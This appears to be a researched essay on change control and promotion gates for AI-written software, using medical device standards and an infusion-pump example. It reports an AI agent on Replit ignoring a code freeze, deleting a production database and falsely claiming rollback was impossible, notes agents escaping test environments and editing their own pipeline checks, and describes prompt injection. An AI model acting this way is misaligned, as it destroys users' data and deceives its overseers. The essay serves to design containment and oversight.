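# Promotion gates for AI-generated changes: what medical software change control offers

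## What problem do promotion gates solve?

A promotion gate is a checkpoint between writing software and using it. A change stops there until it meets stated conditions and someone has recorded the evidence. A change that passes the last gate enters production, the live system that users or patients depend on. Medical device makers have long worked this way, because a software fault in an infusion pump can injure a patient before anyone notices it. Pharmaceutical companies, payment processors, aviation and government computing follow similar rules. In all of these fields, "change" covers code, configuration (the settings that determine how a system runs and who can access it), database structure, and controlled documents such as operating procedures.

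People used to write almost all of these changes, but AI agents now write many of them. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, for instance to edit files and run commands. An organisation that uses agents has to decide which of the agents' changes may reach production, and on what evidence.

### From an edit to production

Suppose a company makes an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a steady rate. The pump's software computes a flow rate in millilitres per hour from the prescribed dose and the patient's weight. Nurses complain that the decimals clutter the display, so the company decides to round the flow rate to the nearest whole number.

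The work begins in a development environment, a separate copy of the system with its own data and access rights. Mistakes there do little harm, because no pump on a ward runs from it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual workflow. A developer opens a branch, a separate version of the code that other people's edits don't affect, and records each set of related edits as a commit, which the team can later reverse. When the work is ready, the developer submits a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can inspect and send back for correction. Merging it puts the change into the main branch, the shared version from which the company builds its releases. The pull request is a gate, and it usually requires that the automated tests pass and that somebody other than the author approves.

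Much of what follows is automated through continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD), in which programs build and test the software after each edit and may then move it towards production. As *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) explains, teams define the steps and conditions of such a pipeline in configuration files. Many of a company's gates are therefore text that a person or an agent can edit.

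Promotion means moving a change from one environment to the next. In the test environment, testers run the new pump software on invented patients and compare the results with the written requirements. The change leaves only when every required test has passed and someone has explained any earlier failures. It then moves to staging, a close copy of production with the same settings, pump models and links to hospital records. Faults caused by the environment tend to appear here, such as an older pump whose screen cannot show the new format. Before release to production, a person with the authority to approve the change must do so, based on the record from the earlier gates. The company also keeps the previous working version ready so that it can return to it, which is called a rollback.

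The number of steps varies. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, cites one recommended sequence for releasing AI agents themselves: replay of past cases, a sandbox, a trial with a small share of users, independent review and wider release. Gates can also have more than two outcomes. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, defines a deployment gate that releases the software if the tests pass and cover enough of the system, blocks it if they fail, and leaves the decision to a person if the results are inconclusive or the coverage is too low.

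All of this depends on the company shipping the same thing that it tested. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), which concerns the promotion of AI systems, explicitly requires that the exact package that was evaluated be the one that goes live, and that the evidence come from that version and not from a predecessor. If a developer corrects one line of the pump software after the staging tests, the company is about to release a program it has not tested.

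### Verification and validation

Verification provides evidence that software meets its specified requirements, while validation provides evidence that it meets its users' needs and is fit for its intended use. Suppose the written requirement for the pump is to round the flow rate to the nearest whole millilitre per hour. A tester enters a case that works out at 83.6, the pump shows 84, and after a few hundred such cases the change passes verification. Then a nurse on a newborn ward sets up the pump for a patient who needs 0.4 millilitres per hour, and the pump rounds this to zero and delivers nothing. Testing against the requirement could not have found this problem, because the code meets the requirement and the requirement itself is wrong.

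The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, makes the same distinction. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) counts testing as a verification activity, along with code inspections and other analyses, and defines validation as evidence that specifications "conform to user needs and intended uses". The agency acknowledges that nobody can test forever and that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough. It expects a level of confidence that increases with the harm the software could do.

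Validation also lapses when the software changes. After even a slight change, FDA expects the manufacturer to establish the validation again. The manufacturer has to determine how the change affects the rest of the system, then do regression testing, which means retesting unchanged parts that the change may have broken. Software is in a validated state if its validation still holds because the manufacturer has controlled every later change. The baseline is the set of approved requirements, code and tests against which the manufacturer judges the next change. International device standards turn these expectations into a procedure, which manufacturers apply at gates.

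### What the recall figures show

Changes to a product that has already passed once still need careful checking because they can introduce new defects. The best-known evidence comes from FDA, which analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 (7.7%) to software failures. Of those 242, 192 (79%) were caused by defects introduced when the software was changed after its initial production and distribution.

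The agency's explanation of why software behaves like this still holds up. A program takes different paths for different inputs, so a defect on a rarely used path can go unnoticed until long after release. A small edit can cause serious problems elsewhere. Because code is easy to change, managers are tempted to control it less tightly than hardware. The people who maintain a program may also have had no part in writing it.

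Among recalled devices, then, most software failures came from changes made after the first release. But the 79% can't be used to work out how often changes fail, because FDA did not report how many software changes manufacturers made in those years. If they made 5,000, about one in 26 led to a recall; if they made 500,000, about one in 2,600. A product also has one first release and perhaps dozens of later ones, so changes could account for most of the failures even if each was safer than the original release. The devices are now around thirty years old.

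Newer recall data neither confirm nor refute the 79% figure, because they do not show when a fault was introduced. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 43,100 recalls of devices without AI that had reached the market through FDA's 510(k) route, the usual one for moderate-risk devices. Software was the root cause in 3,715 of them, about 9%, which is close to the older share. Of the software recalls, 3,103 are labeled "software design", 157 "software design change" and 126 "software change control". The last two labels cover fewer than 8% of software recalls, but changes may have caused more, because a design error introduced in a product's fifth release can also be labeled "software design".

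*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to linking how often a device changes with how often it fails. It followed 373 high-risk devices that FDA approved between 2008 and 2019. Each additional approved modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. This doesn't show that modifications cause recalls, since heavy use of a device could lead to more of both. It is also weak evidence about software, because two thirds of the modifications concerned manufacturing processes such as sterilisation.

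### What agents produce, and how fast

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes how a coding agent can take a feature request in ordinary language, plan the steps, write the code, write and run tests, look for the cause of any failure and prepare a pull request. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) outlines how the agent repeats these steps, calling the build system, the tests and the version-control system, until it treats the task as complete. At the pump company, a manager could type in the nurses' complaint and get back a finished proposal.

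Agents write documentation and configuration as well as code. When Mazloomzadeh and colleagues sorted 9,428 pull requests from five agents by task, documentation, dependency management (tracking the outside software a program relies on) and testing were among the most frequent. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests to files that tools use to set up servers, networks and access rights. Excluding those from routine automation bots, 12.3% showed traces of an AI agent. Some developers had also submitted agents' work under their own names, with the agent visible only in the commit details. A configuration change can open a network path or grant a permission as soon as a tool applies it, so a gate that checks only code would miss some of the most dangerous changes.

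Sometimes the agent changes the pipeline along with the program. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) reports that about 4.5% of agents' pull requests from June and July 2025 altered both application code and deployment infrastructure, which includes the pipeline files. Between 43% and 56% of these, depending on the dataset, merged without outside review, typically in about half an hour. Soualhi and Suleiman warn that verification becomes circular when one change contains both the program and the checks on it, because passing those checks is then little evidence that the program works.

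The case for gates does not depend on agents being worse programmers than people, and there is little evidence that they are. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often developers later reverted, or undid, a pull request, which gives a rate per change that the recall data lack. The rate was 11.5% for human authors, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, and 14.5% for Devin, an agent from the company Cognition. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' merged pull requests were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely. However, reverting a pull request in an open-source project is very different from recalling a device, and both datasets end in 2025, several generations of models ago.

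Promotion gates address the volume of changes that AI coding tools produce. Demirer and colleagues used the records of more than 100,000 developers to estimate that adopting these tools, up to and including agents that work alone, raises commits by 180% and pull requests by about 150%, but releases by only 30%. They attribute the gap to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing pull requests. By these figures, there are nearly twice as many pull requests per release as before.

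As an illustration that combines these two unrelated datasets, a team that handles 100 pull requests a month at the human revert rate would revert 11 or 12 of them. If agents raised the number to 250 and every pull request were as reliable as Codex's, the team would revert about 15. A more reliable author can therefore leave a team with more bad changes to find. For this reason, *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes that companies stop counting what agents generate and instead count "production-qualified" changes, those that have passed the relevant review, testing, security, deployment and operational gates.

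### Containing the agent and deciding on its output

A human developer working on the pump software mostly edits code, while an agent given the same task also runs commands, installs packages and queries databases, sometimes with wide access rights. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company with roughly 406,000 lines of code, including SQL database code. An engineer there lets Anthropic's Claude Code run with elevated permissions and commit under the engineer's identity. The company made 232 production deployments in 126 days, almost two a day. At least 29% of its commits had an AI co-author, and the true share is higher because only two of the five developers label such commits.

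An agent can therefore do damage before it submits anything for a gate to stop. Suppose the agent at the pump company finds too little data in the test environment, comes across a password for a hospital's live database, and copies patient records to fill the gap. The rounding change it submits afterwards may still be faultless. Conversely, an agent may work in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what its commands can read, alter or reach. It may touch nothing it shouldn't and still submit the version that gives a newborn no medicine.

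An organisation therefore has to settle how to contain the agent while it works and how to decide whether its output may go into production. Containment depends on environments and access rights, and it has to hold throughout the agent's run. Promotion is a judgement about a finished change, and the organisation can take as long over it as the evidence requires. Promotion still depends on containment, because an agent whose credentials let it write directly to production can bypass every gate, however strict.

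## How does a software change reach a released medical device?

Medical device makers generally organise their software work around the standard IEC 62304, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2006 and amended in 2015. The current text, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), sets out what a manufacturer must do and document when developing software and, separately, when maintaining it after release. IEC considers maintenance as important as development because many incidents in the field come from servicing and maintenance, including inappropriate updates.

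Under the IEC standard, a change to released software begins as a written request. The manufacturer analyses and approves the request, works out how the change could harm patients, implements it, repeats the affected tests and releases the new version if certain conditions hold. The manufacturer records later faults in problem reports, which lead to new requests. The manufacturer also decides which staff do each task and how to format the records. The standard covers the release of the software, but other standards and the law govern the last gate, which is the validation and final release of the device.

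### A change to a rounding function

In another invented change to the infusion pump, the company decides to show rates to one decimal place after the trouble with whole numbers on the newborn ward, so 5.04 millilitres per hour appears as 5.0. The display gets its numbers from a small rounding function, which has so far kept two decimals. A programmer edits the function to keep one, and the screen now looks the way the nurses wanted.

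The pump's dose-limit check uses the same function. The hospital sets a maximum rate for each drug, and the pump is supposed to reject anything higher. The check rounds the requested rate before comparing it with the maximum. With a maximum of 5.0, the old software rejected 5.04. The new software rounds 5.04 to 5.0, which doesn't exceed the maximum, so the pump starts. The motor still runs at 5.04, but the nurse sees 5.0 on the screen.

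The pump can accept a value nearly 0.05 above any limit. At a limit of 5.0, an excess of 0.04 is less than 1% and would do little harm. But for a concentrated drug with a limit of 0.1, the pump would accept 0.14, which is 40% over the limit.

### Safety classes

The software's safety class determines how much work the manufacturer must do, and it reflects the worst harm that a software failure could cause. When assigning the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, however unlikely that is. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) introduced a risk-based approach that lets the manufacturer take account of protections outside the software, such as a mechanical valve that limits the flow.

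| Class | Worst result of a software failure, given outside protections | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | Plan the work, write requirements, test the whole system, control versions, handle problem reports, analyse each change for new causes of harm |
| B | Injury, but not serious injury | All of class A, and also design the architecture, verify individual units, test how they work together, manage software risks, check whether a change interferes with existing protections |
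| C | Death or serious injury | All of class B, and also document a detailed design for each unit, apply stricter criteria for accepting units, separate parts of the program where safety depends on it |

The pump's software is class C, because an overdose can kill. A manufacturer may put part of a program in a lower class if it can justify the separation between that part and the rest. The pump company might do this with some of the display code, but not with the rounding function, because the limit check relies on it. A programmer who thinks the function is only display code may not realise that the limit check uses it.

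For a fault like this one, the step from class A to class B matters most. According to OpenRegulatory's *SOP Change Management*, a template procedure for device makers, the manufacturer must analyse whether a change affects safety in every class, but must analyse its effect on existing protections only in classes B and C.

### Request and approval

A change request is a written specification of a software change. Under clause 6.2, the manufacturer analyses how each request would affect its organisation, the released software and any systems connected to it, then decides whether to approve it. Clause 8.2 is part of configuration management, the practice of tracking which file versions make up each product. It allows staff to alter a controlled item only in response to an approved request.

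The template from OpenRegulatory shows how a small company might do this. Anyone in the company can propose a change, and the product manager writes it up as a ticket. The product manager, the head of software development and a regulatory affairs manager evaluate it together. They consider whether the change is feasible and suits the company's strategy, whether it adds risks or weakens an existing protection, and whether it is significant enough to involve an outside body. Their evaluation goes into a list of changes and their decisions go into the ticket.

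This procedure is weakest in how it handles bug fixes. Once the evaluators class a request as a bug fix, the product manager continues the evaluation in a separate list. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device regulation, warns against leaving product managers or support staff to assess risk alone, and against assessing it only at the start and only from the request. Judging the risk of a change requires knowing how people use the device and how the software is built. The institute assigns the task to a team that includes a risk manager and a software architect, and adds doctors if the user interface changes.

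At the pump company, the request reads "show the flow rate to one decimal place". It doesn't mention the dose limit, and the evaluators could reasonably treat it as cosmetic. The danger comes from how the programmer later carries out the request, so the company can't count on this gate to catch the fault. The gate can still produce a useful record. Besides the request, the evaluation, the names and the date, the approval should state that the scope is limited to the display, with no change to the rate calculation or the limit check.

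### Risk analysis of the change

Clause 7.4 requires the manufacturer to determine whether a change adds a new cause of harm and whether it calls for further protection. For classes B and C, the manufacturer must also determine whether the change could interfere with an existing risk control measure (a protection built in to reduce a known risk), such as the dose-limit check.

An analyst should catch the rounding fault at this step. To assess the effect on existing measures, the analyst has to list every part of the program that uses the rounding function, which will include the limit check. The same list would also work for the system-wide analysis that FDA expects after any change.

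Good records make this practical. FDA recommends traceability, meaning recorded links between each requirement, the code that implements it, the tests that check it and the risks it affects. With those links, the analyst can trace the rounding function to the hazard "rate above the drug's maximum", so the company doesn't have to depend on somebody remembering that the limit check rounds its input.

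If the company analyses the risk only once, when the change is requested, the analysts will look at the display code and find nothing wrong. They have to look again after the programmer has decided which code to edit. The approval should state the scope of the change, and it would help to send the change back for analysis if an edit touches anything outside that scope.

The problem is easy to fix once someone has noticed it. The programmer can restore the shared function and write a separate one for the display, which leaves the limit check as it was. Alternatively, the limit check could compare the unrounded rate with the maximum. That might be the better design, but it changes a risk control measure and so needs more analysis and testing.

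This gate produces an entry in the risk management file, the record of the device's risks. The entry should name the code the analysts examined, the hazards they considered and the reasons for their conclusion. A hurried auditor would accept an entry that reads only "no impact on safety", but nobody could tell from it whether the analysts had looked at the limit check.

### Implementation and repeated verification

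After approval, the manufacturer makes the change by following much the same steps as in the original development. In IEC's outline of maintenance, the change goes from clause 6.3 back through architecture, detailed design, coding, integration and system testing. Under clause 8.2, the manufacturer identifies which activities it must repeat because of the change, and repeats any verification that the change has invalidated. FDA describes this as a "mini life cycle" for each change to an approved product, and wants the manufacturer to update the specifications before anyone edits the code.

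FDA holds that even a small change reopens the question of validation, but it does not require manufacturers to repeat every test. The amount of work depends on the kind of change, the parts it affects and what those parts do. FDA points out that a manufacturer can limit this work by documenting how its modules depend on one another and by keeping its old tests, which it would otherwise have to replace.

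Regression testing starts with regression analysis, in which someone reviews the requirements, design, code and existing tests to decide which tests need rerunning after the change. Testers then run those tests and compare the new results with the old ones, but the analysis can miss a relevant test. If the pump company's analysts have overlooked the limit check, for example, they may not select its tests. A company with automated tests can reduce this risk by running all of them after every change.

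Even the full set of tests could miss the rounding fault. Suppose the existing tests for the limit check use a maximum of 5.0 and try two rates, 4.0 and 6.0. The new software correctly accepts the first and refuses the second. Together the two tests exercise both outcomes of the comparison, which testers call full branch coverage. FDA considers branch coverage a minimum for most software and insufficient on its own for software that demands high integrity. A test at 5.1, the lowest rate above the maximum that the pump's new display can show, would also miss the fault, because the pump correctly refuses that rate. Among rates with two decimals, only 5.01 to 5.04 expose the fault.

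A careful tester would try such a rate, because programs often go wrong at the edge of a permitted range. FDA lists this technique, boundary value analysis, among the ways to choose test cases. It also advises that testing be independent of coding and that testers define the expected result beforehand. The rounding function has its own test, which checks that 5.04 stays 5.04 and fails after the edit. The programmer, who wanted the new behaviour, may simply change the expected result to 5.0, which would remove the test suite's only warning.

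Regression testing is therefore a second chance to catch the fault, but only if the existing tests include a value just above the limit. FDA notes that when testing finds no errors, the testing may have been superficial. The records from this stage include the updated specification, the tests chosen and why, the expected and actual results, the software version, the equipment, the date and the tester's name.

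### Release

Clause 5.8 sets the conditions for release. The manufacturer must confirm that it has completed verification and all the other activities in its plan. It must list the remaining known faults and judge whether each is safe to release. It must also record which version it is releasing and how it built that version, archive a copy, and make sure that the same version reaches customers intact. Class A software is exempt from some of these requirements, including the evaluation of remaining faults.

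These conditions test whether the earlier work is complete but can't show whether it was good. If nobody at the pump company has noticed the rounding fault, it isn't on the list of known faults and the release goes ahead. The gate would block the release if, for example, a tester had reported that 5.04 passed the limit and nobody had assessed the report.

The release record is still useful because it lets the company rebuild the exact program that was running on a ward if a hospital later reports an overdose. It consists of the version number, the list of remaining faults with an assessment of each, the build instructions and the archived copy.

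Validation of the whole device is a further step that IEC 62304 does not cover. FDA recommends testing at the user's site on the actual hardware and repeating some of the developer's tests there, including tests of safety requirements. Nurses trying the new screen would probably confirm that it is easier to read, but they would find the rounding fault only if one of them happened to enter a rate just above a limit.

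### When the manufacturer needs outside approval

IEC 62304 is a standard, not a law. *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, explains that FDA recognises the 2015 version, so manufacturers can declare conformity with it in their applications. The legal duty to control changes comes from quality management rules. Since 2 February 2026, the US rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems.

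ISO 13485 requires the manufacturer to determine how much each design change matters for the device's function, performance, usability, safety, intended use and legal requirements. Before implementing the change, the manufacturer must review it, verify it, validate it where appropriate and approve it. The review must cover devices already delivered as well as those still in production. FDA regards the ISO 13485 requirements, taken as a whole, as substantially similar to its previous rules. However, its software validation guidance dates from 2002, and the agency encourages manufacturers to check the current regulation too.

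Sometimes the manufacturer also needs a regulator's agreement. In the United States, infusion pumps usually reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which FDA clears a device after comparing it with one already on sale. According to the Johner Institute, two kinds of software change to such a device do not need a new submission: those that only improve security, and those that only bring the software back into line with its specification, such as replacing a mistaken "less than" sign with "less than or equal to".

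Any other change needs a new submission if it creates a new cause of significant harm or a new hazardous situation that could lead to such harm. It also needs one if it affects an existing risk control measure, requires a new one, or impairs clinical performance. Some changes, such as rewriting the software in another programming language or moving it to a new operating system, fall in a grey area, and FDA encourages manufacturers to contact it about them. IntuitionLabs notes that a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new 510(k) even when verification and validation succeed.

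The company has changed the pump's specification, so the new display is neither a security improvement nor a correction. If the programmer writes a separate rounding function for the display, the change meets the remaining conditions, and the company records its reasons and releases the new version without asking FDA. If the programmer edits the shared function, the change alters a risk control measure and needs a new submission.

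But the company answers these questions itself, using the same analysis from the earlier steps. If its analysts overlooked the limit check, they will file a memo explaining why no submission is needed, and FDA will not see the change before it reaches patients. So the regulatory test does not independently guard against a poor impact analysis. It still helps by making the company ask explicitly whether the change affects a protection, which may prompt someone to look.

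The European Union gives a similar role to notified bodies, organisations that governments have authorised to assess devices. According to OpenRegulatory, if a change is "significant", the manufacturer has to send its updated technical documentation to the notified body and wait for approval before release. OpenRegulatory warns that auditors vary widely in what they judge significant, and advises a company in doubt to make a decision and document its reasoning. Its template cites MDCG 2020-3, guidance that EU authorities wrote for devices that still hold certificates under older law. In the United States, manufacturers can avoid some repeat submissions by having FDA authorise a plan for specified changes in advance.

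### Problem reports

Suppose the pump passes every gate with the fault in it. Three months later, a hospital pharmacist compares the pump's log with the drug limits and finds an infusion that ran at 0.14 when the maximum was 0.1. She reports it to the company.

Under Clause 9, the company then opens a problem report, investigates the cause and assesses how the fault affects safety. It decides whom to tell, which could include regulators and every hospital with the new version. If the software needs correcting, the company raises a change request, and the correction goes through the same gates as the original change. Afterwards it verifies that the correction has solved the problem, and it keeps the records to look for patterns across reports.

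FDA wants manufacturers to correct each fault and also treat it as a possible symptom of a deficient process. It observes that software developers often repeat mistakes because they don't look for the root cause. At the pump company, the root cause is that the company let someone alter a shared function based on a risk analysis that covered only the display, rather than the programmer's edit itself. The company could sensibly respond by requiring a list of every use of a function before anyone edits it, and by searching the program for other safety checks that round their input.

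### Criticisms of the standard

Many software teams work iteratively, building and releasing in small steps and revising the requirements as they learn. The Johner Institute, in a review of an earlier draft of the second edition of IEC 62304, complains that the standard suits this style poorly. Its main diagram and chapter order suggest a fixed sequence of plan, requirements, then architecture. A company that followed this literally would have to choose its tools before it knew what it was building. The draft mentioned agile development, a common form of iterative work, but illustrated it with the V-model, a diagram that pairs each design stage with a later testing stage.

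Defenders of IEC 62304 say it does not require a predetermined order of activities. The standard prescribes no particular life-cycle model and makes manufacturers responsible for choosing one and fitting the required tasks to it. Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* acknowledges that many people read the standard as a fixed sequence, but maintains that they shouldn't. FDA also recognises AAMI TIR45, a separate guide to agile methods for medical device software.

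The defenders are right that the text lets a team repeat the whole cycle every two weeks. But every release has to meet the conditions of clause 5.8, so a company that deployed almost twice a day, like the database company whose engineer works with Claude Code, would need almost two complete release records a day. Programs can assemble most of each record, including the version, the test results and the build log, but someone still has to decide whether each known fault is safe to release.

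A more worrying criticism, from the Johner Institute, is that the standard's chapter on requirements is so muddled that some manufacturers write specifications that satisfy the standard but are useless to developers. The institute reports that even large corporations sometimes keep two versions, one for auditors and one for developers. The gates then lose much of their value, because the company approves changes against a document its developers don't use. The institute also finds that many manufacturers don't understand how the maintenance and problem-resolution clauses fit together, since both include requirements for problem reports.

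The people revising the standard accept some of this. Christian Kaestner is helping to draft the new edition. In *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, a webinar from the requirements software vendor Jama Software, he says manufacturers kept ending up in class C. The 2015 amendment was meant to help them, but he considers it debatable whether it did. The amendment also made allowances for legacy software, meaning products already on the market without enough evidence that their makers had followed the standard. Kaestner says some manufacturers have used these allowances "to cheat".

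### The second edition

Replacing the standard has proved difficult. IEC's *Health software*, a 2019 draft of the second edition, reports that an earlier version failed to win approval in a February 2018 vote. The 2019 draft did not advance either, and the project was marked as withdrawn around the end of 2021. IEC's working group started again and in 2025 circulated a first committee draft, which drew just under 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that a second committee draft would follow within weeks. It expects a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029, although IEC's own forecast is October 2028. Until the new edition is published, manufacturers can claim conformity only with the current one, as IntuitionLabs points out.

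The drafters plan to replace the three safety classes with two levels of "process rigour". The lower level roughly matches class A, and the higher one combines B and C. A German committee is discussing whether manufacturers could keep the distinction between B and C within the higher level, which would largely undo the simplification. The new edition would also apply to all health software, including fitness apps and hospital information systems. According to Jama Software, it would also include an annex on methods such as agile and require manufacturers to control whatever they need to recreate the software, such as the compiler, which turns source code into a form the device can run.

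The gates are likely to remain. The Johner Institute compared the current edition with an earlier draft and found the same headings in both for analysing modifications, managing the risk of changes, change control and problem resolution.

The revision covers AI only briefly. The first committee draft contained new requirements for planning AI development, but IntuitionLabs reports that by July 2026 this material had moved to an annex that imposes no new obligations. The annex concerns AI inside the product, such as a program that reads scans. As for AI used to build the product, the draft's scope excludes validation of software tools used to design devices, according to *Medical device software*, a notice of the draft from the British standards body BSI.

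## Can separate environments contain an AI agent?

The gates in IEC 62304 control a change from request to release, but they only work if there is no other way into production. Regulated companies try to ensure this with separate environments and restricted access rights. These can contain an AI agent for most ordinary work if its permissions make forbidden actions impossible. Telling the agent to stay out of production is not enough. Even technical limits can fail, as OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 when agents got out of their test environments.

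### What the rules require

US government systems draw their security rules from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Its control CM-4(1) requires an organisation to analyse changes in a separate test environment before putting them into the operational one. The separation may be physical, or it may be logical, meaning that software enforces it on shared equipment. Testing must not affect the live system, which prevents a faulty pump build from disrupting a ward. Live information must not leak into testing, which keeps patient records off a tester's laptop. Analysts must look for deliberate malice as well as flaws. myctrl.tools' *CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments*, a copy of the control, lists it under the high-impact baseline, the set of controls for the most critical systems.

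Control CM-5 requires the organisation to define, document, approve and enforce restrictions on who has access to make changes, so that a well-meaning developer can't skip the tests by repairing the live system directly. An enhancement, CM-5(5), limits privileges in production and requires regular reviews of them. NIST includes it because a change to one component can have far-reaching effects, and developers sometimes don't know what depends on that component.

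Companies that handle payment cards follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). Under Requirement 6.5.3, they must separate pre-production environments from production and enforce the separation with access controls. Pre-production environments change constantly and are often less secure, so without a barrier their weaknesses could spread to the live system. Requirement 6.5.5 allows live card numbers in testing only if the test environment has all the protections the standard demands for real card data. Under 6.5.6, companies must remove test data and test accounts before a system goes live, because an attacker could use them to get in. The standard also separates the roles of people who work in pre-production and production, a form of segregation of duties.

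The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), which covers computer systems in drug manufacturing, is less specific about environments and doesn't require a separate one for testing. It allows changes, including configuration changes, only under a defined procedure. It also restricts access to authorised persons and requires a record whenever someone grants, alters or cancels an access right. These rules prevent untraceable changes. The annex also calls for a documented assessment of whether test environments are adequate, so that a company doesn't rely on results from an unsuitable one.

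In July 2025, European inspectors and PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on a revision, announced in PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025). The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, is much more detailed than the current version. It would require personal accounts, the lowest privileges needed for each job, networks divided by strict firewalls, and backups on a different network from the original data. It still has no clause requiring a separate test environment, although it would require companies to finish validation before use, with documented exceptions.

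The revised Annex 11 was still not in force in late 2026, so drug makers remained under the 2011 text. By April, the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but still had to review them in detail, according to Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the Commission. When PIC/S (2026) revised its guide in September, it updated the annex on reference samples but did not change Annex 11. In November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* described the companion annex on AI as still a consultation draft.

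### Software that stays where people put it

All these rules rest on the assumption that unvalidated software stays where it is until a person moves it, which was reasonable when the rules were written. A new build of the pump software can sit in the test environment for a year and do nothing to leave it. If the build reaches a ward too early, somebody has copied it there, by mistake or on purpose, so a company can protect production largely by controlling what people do.

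These documents are worded as though people make the changes. NIST refers to "qualified and authorized individuals" who may start a change. PCI DSS notes that when roles are separate, two people would have to collude to hide something. The draft Annex 11 requires an audit trail of all manual user interactions, but it is unclear whether that covers a command an agent ran without anyone typing it.

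An AI agent working inside the development environment can also move things out of it. It runs commands, often has credentials (passwords, keys or access tokens), and may be able to reach other networks. A conventional test program stops with an error when it can't find its data, but an agent may look for other data, like the pump company's agent that came across a hospital's password.

For small teams, PCI DSS suggests that a developer who is also an administrator can have a privileged account in development and a separate, limited account in production. This works for a person who knows which account to use for what, but an agent running on that developer's computer with access to everything stored there has both accounts. The engineer whose Claude Code agent commits under his identity has a related problem, because the records no longer show which of them acted. The draft Annex 11 treats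 shared accounts as a violation of data integrity unless they are read-only.

The older rules contain useful precedents. NIST has organisations confine doubtful software and consider possible malice when they test a change. PCI DSS applies some access requirements to programs' accounts as well as people's. But the rules mostly lack limits on what happens within development and on connections from there to the outside world. Companies usually allow the most freedom in development, where coding agents do most of their work.

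### The Replit database

A well-known failure of this kind occurred in July 2025 on Replit, a service where people build and run software by describing it to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using Replit to build an application. By his public account, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no changes without permission. The agent still ran commands that deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data. He tried one anyway and got the data back.

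Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that an agent in development had deleted production data, and called this unacceptable. He announced that Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. It was also working on staging environments and on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code.

The freeze was an instruction in ordinary language, and nothing in the system enforced it. CM-5 requires an organisation to enforce restrictions as well as document them, and CM-4(1) requires testing that can't affect the live system. Either control would have prevented the deletion if Replit had applied it to the agent. A company with ordinary change control wouldn't have let a junior programmer experiment on the live database.

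Separating the databases removes the most direct route to this accident, but it doesn't help if the company promotes a faulty migration (a script that changes a database's structure) written by the agent. Suppose the pump company's agent writes a migration that drops a column of drug limits because no test uses it. Because the databases are separate, running the script in development deletes only invented data, and someone can still reject it before it reaches production. If it passes the gates, it will delete the real limits when it runs in production.

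Lemkin could easily have believed the agent's false statement about the rollback and given up on the data. A company should find out whether it can restore its data by testing the procedure, and the draft Annex 11 would require such tests. The draft would also require backups to be kept physically apart from the originals and off their network, so that a single incident or an agent with broad access can't destroy both.

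### Containment layer by layer

Any one boundary can fail, so companies combine several. Suppose the pump company asks an agent to change the display and move old settings into a new database format.

The innermost layer isolates files and processes. The agent's commands run in a container or a virtual machine that holds little besides a copy of the code. A virtual machine is generally harder to break out of because it has its own operating system core, while programs in a container share the host's. NIST's CM-7(6) and CM-7(7) already require similar confinement for software of doubtful origin. They allow an organisation to run compiled code with little or no warranty only in a confined environment and with explicit approval. An agent that installs packages as it works can bring in a lot of such software.

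Isolation prevents a mistaken delete command from wiping the engineer's computer and keeps the agent away from passwords saved in other folders. But it doesn't protect whatever the company has placed inside the container, such as a settings file with a real password. It also doesn't restrict code that leaves the container. If the agent writes a test script there, the build server may later run it with the server's own access rights. A company therefore has to isolate the machines that run the agent's code as well as the one where the agent wrote it.

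The next layer limits the agent's network connections. The safest rule blocks every connection except those on a list, much as NIST's CM-7(5) allows only approved programs to run and suggests doing the same for network addresses and websites. The pump company might allow connections only to its code repository and an internal store of vetted packages. The agent then couldn't reach a hospital database even if it had the password, send records to an unknown address, or download unvetted code.

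Data can still leave, and instructions can still enter, through the permitted connections. An agent that can write to an outside code repository can also put confidential data there. If the company lets it read documentation on the web, a page may contain text that the agent takes as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. The list of permitted connections also tends to grow. The draft Annex 11 requires regular reviews of firewall rules because people open ports and forget to close them, and a team whose agent keeps stopping at a blocked address will be tempted to add it to the list.

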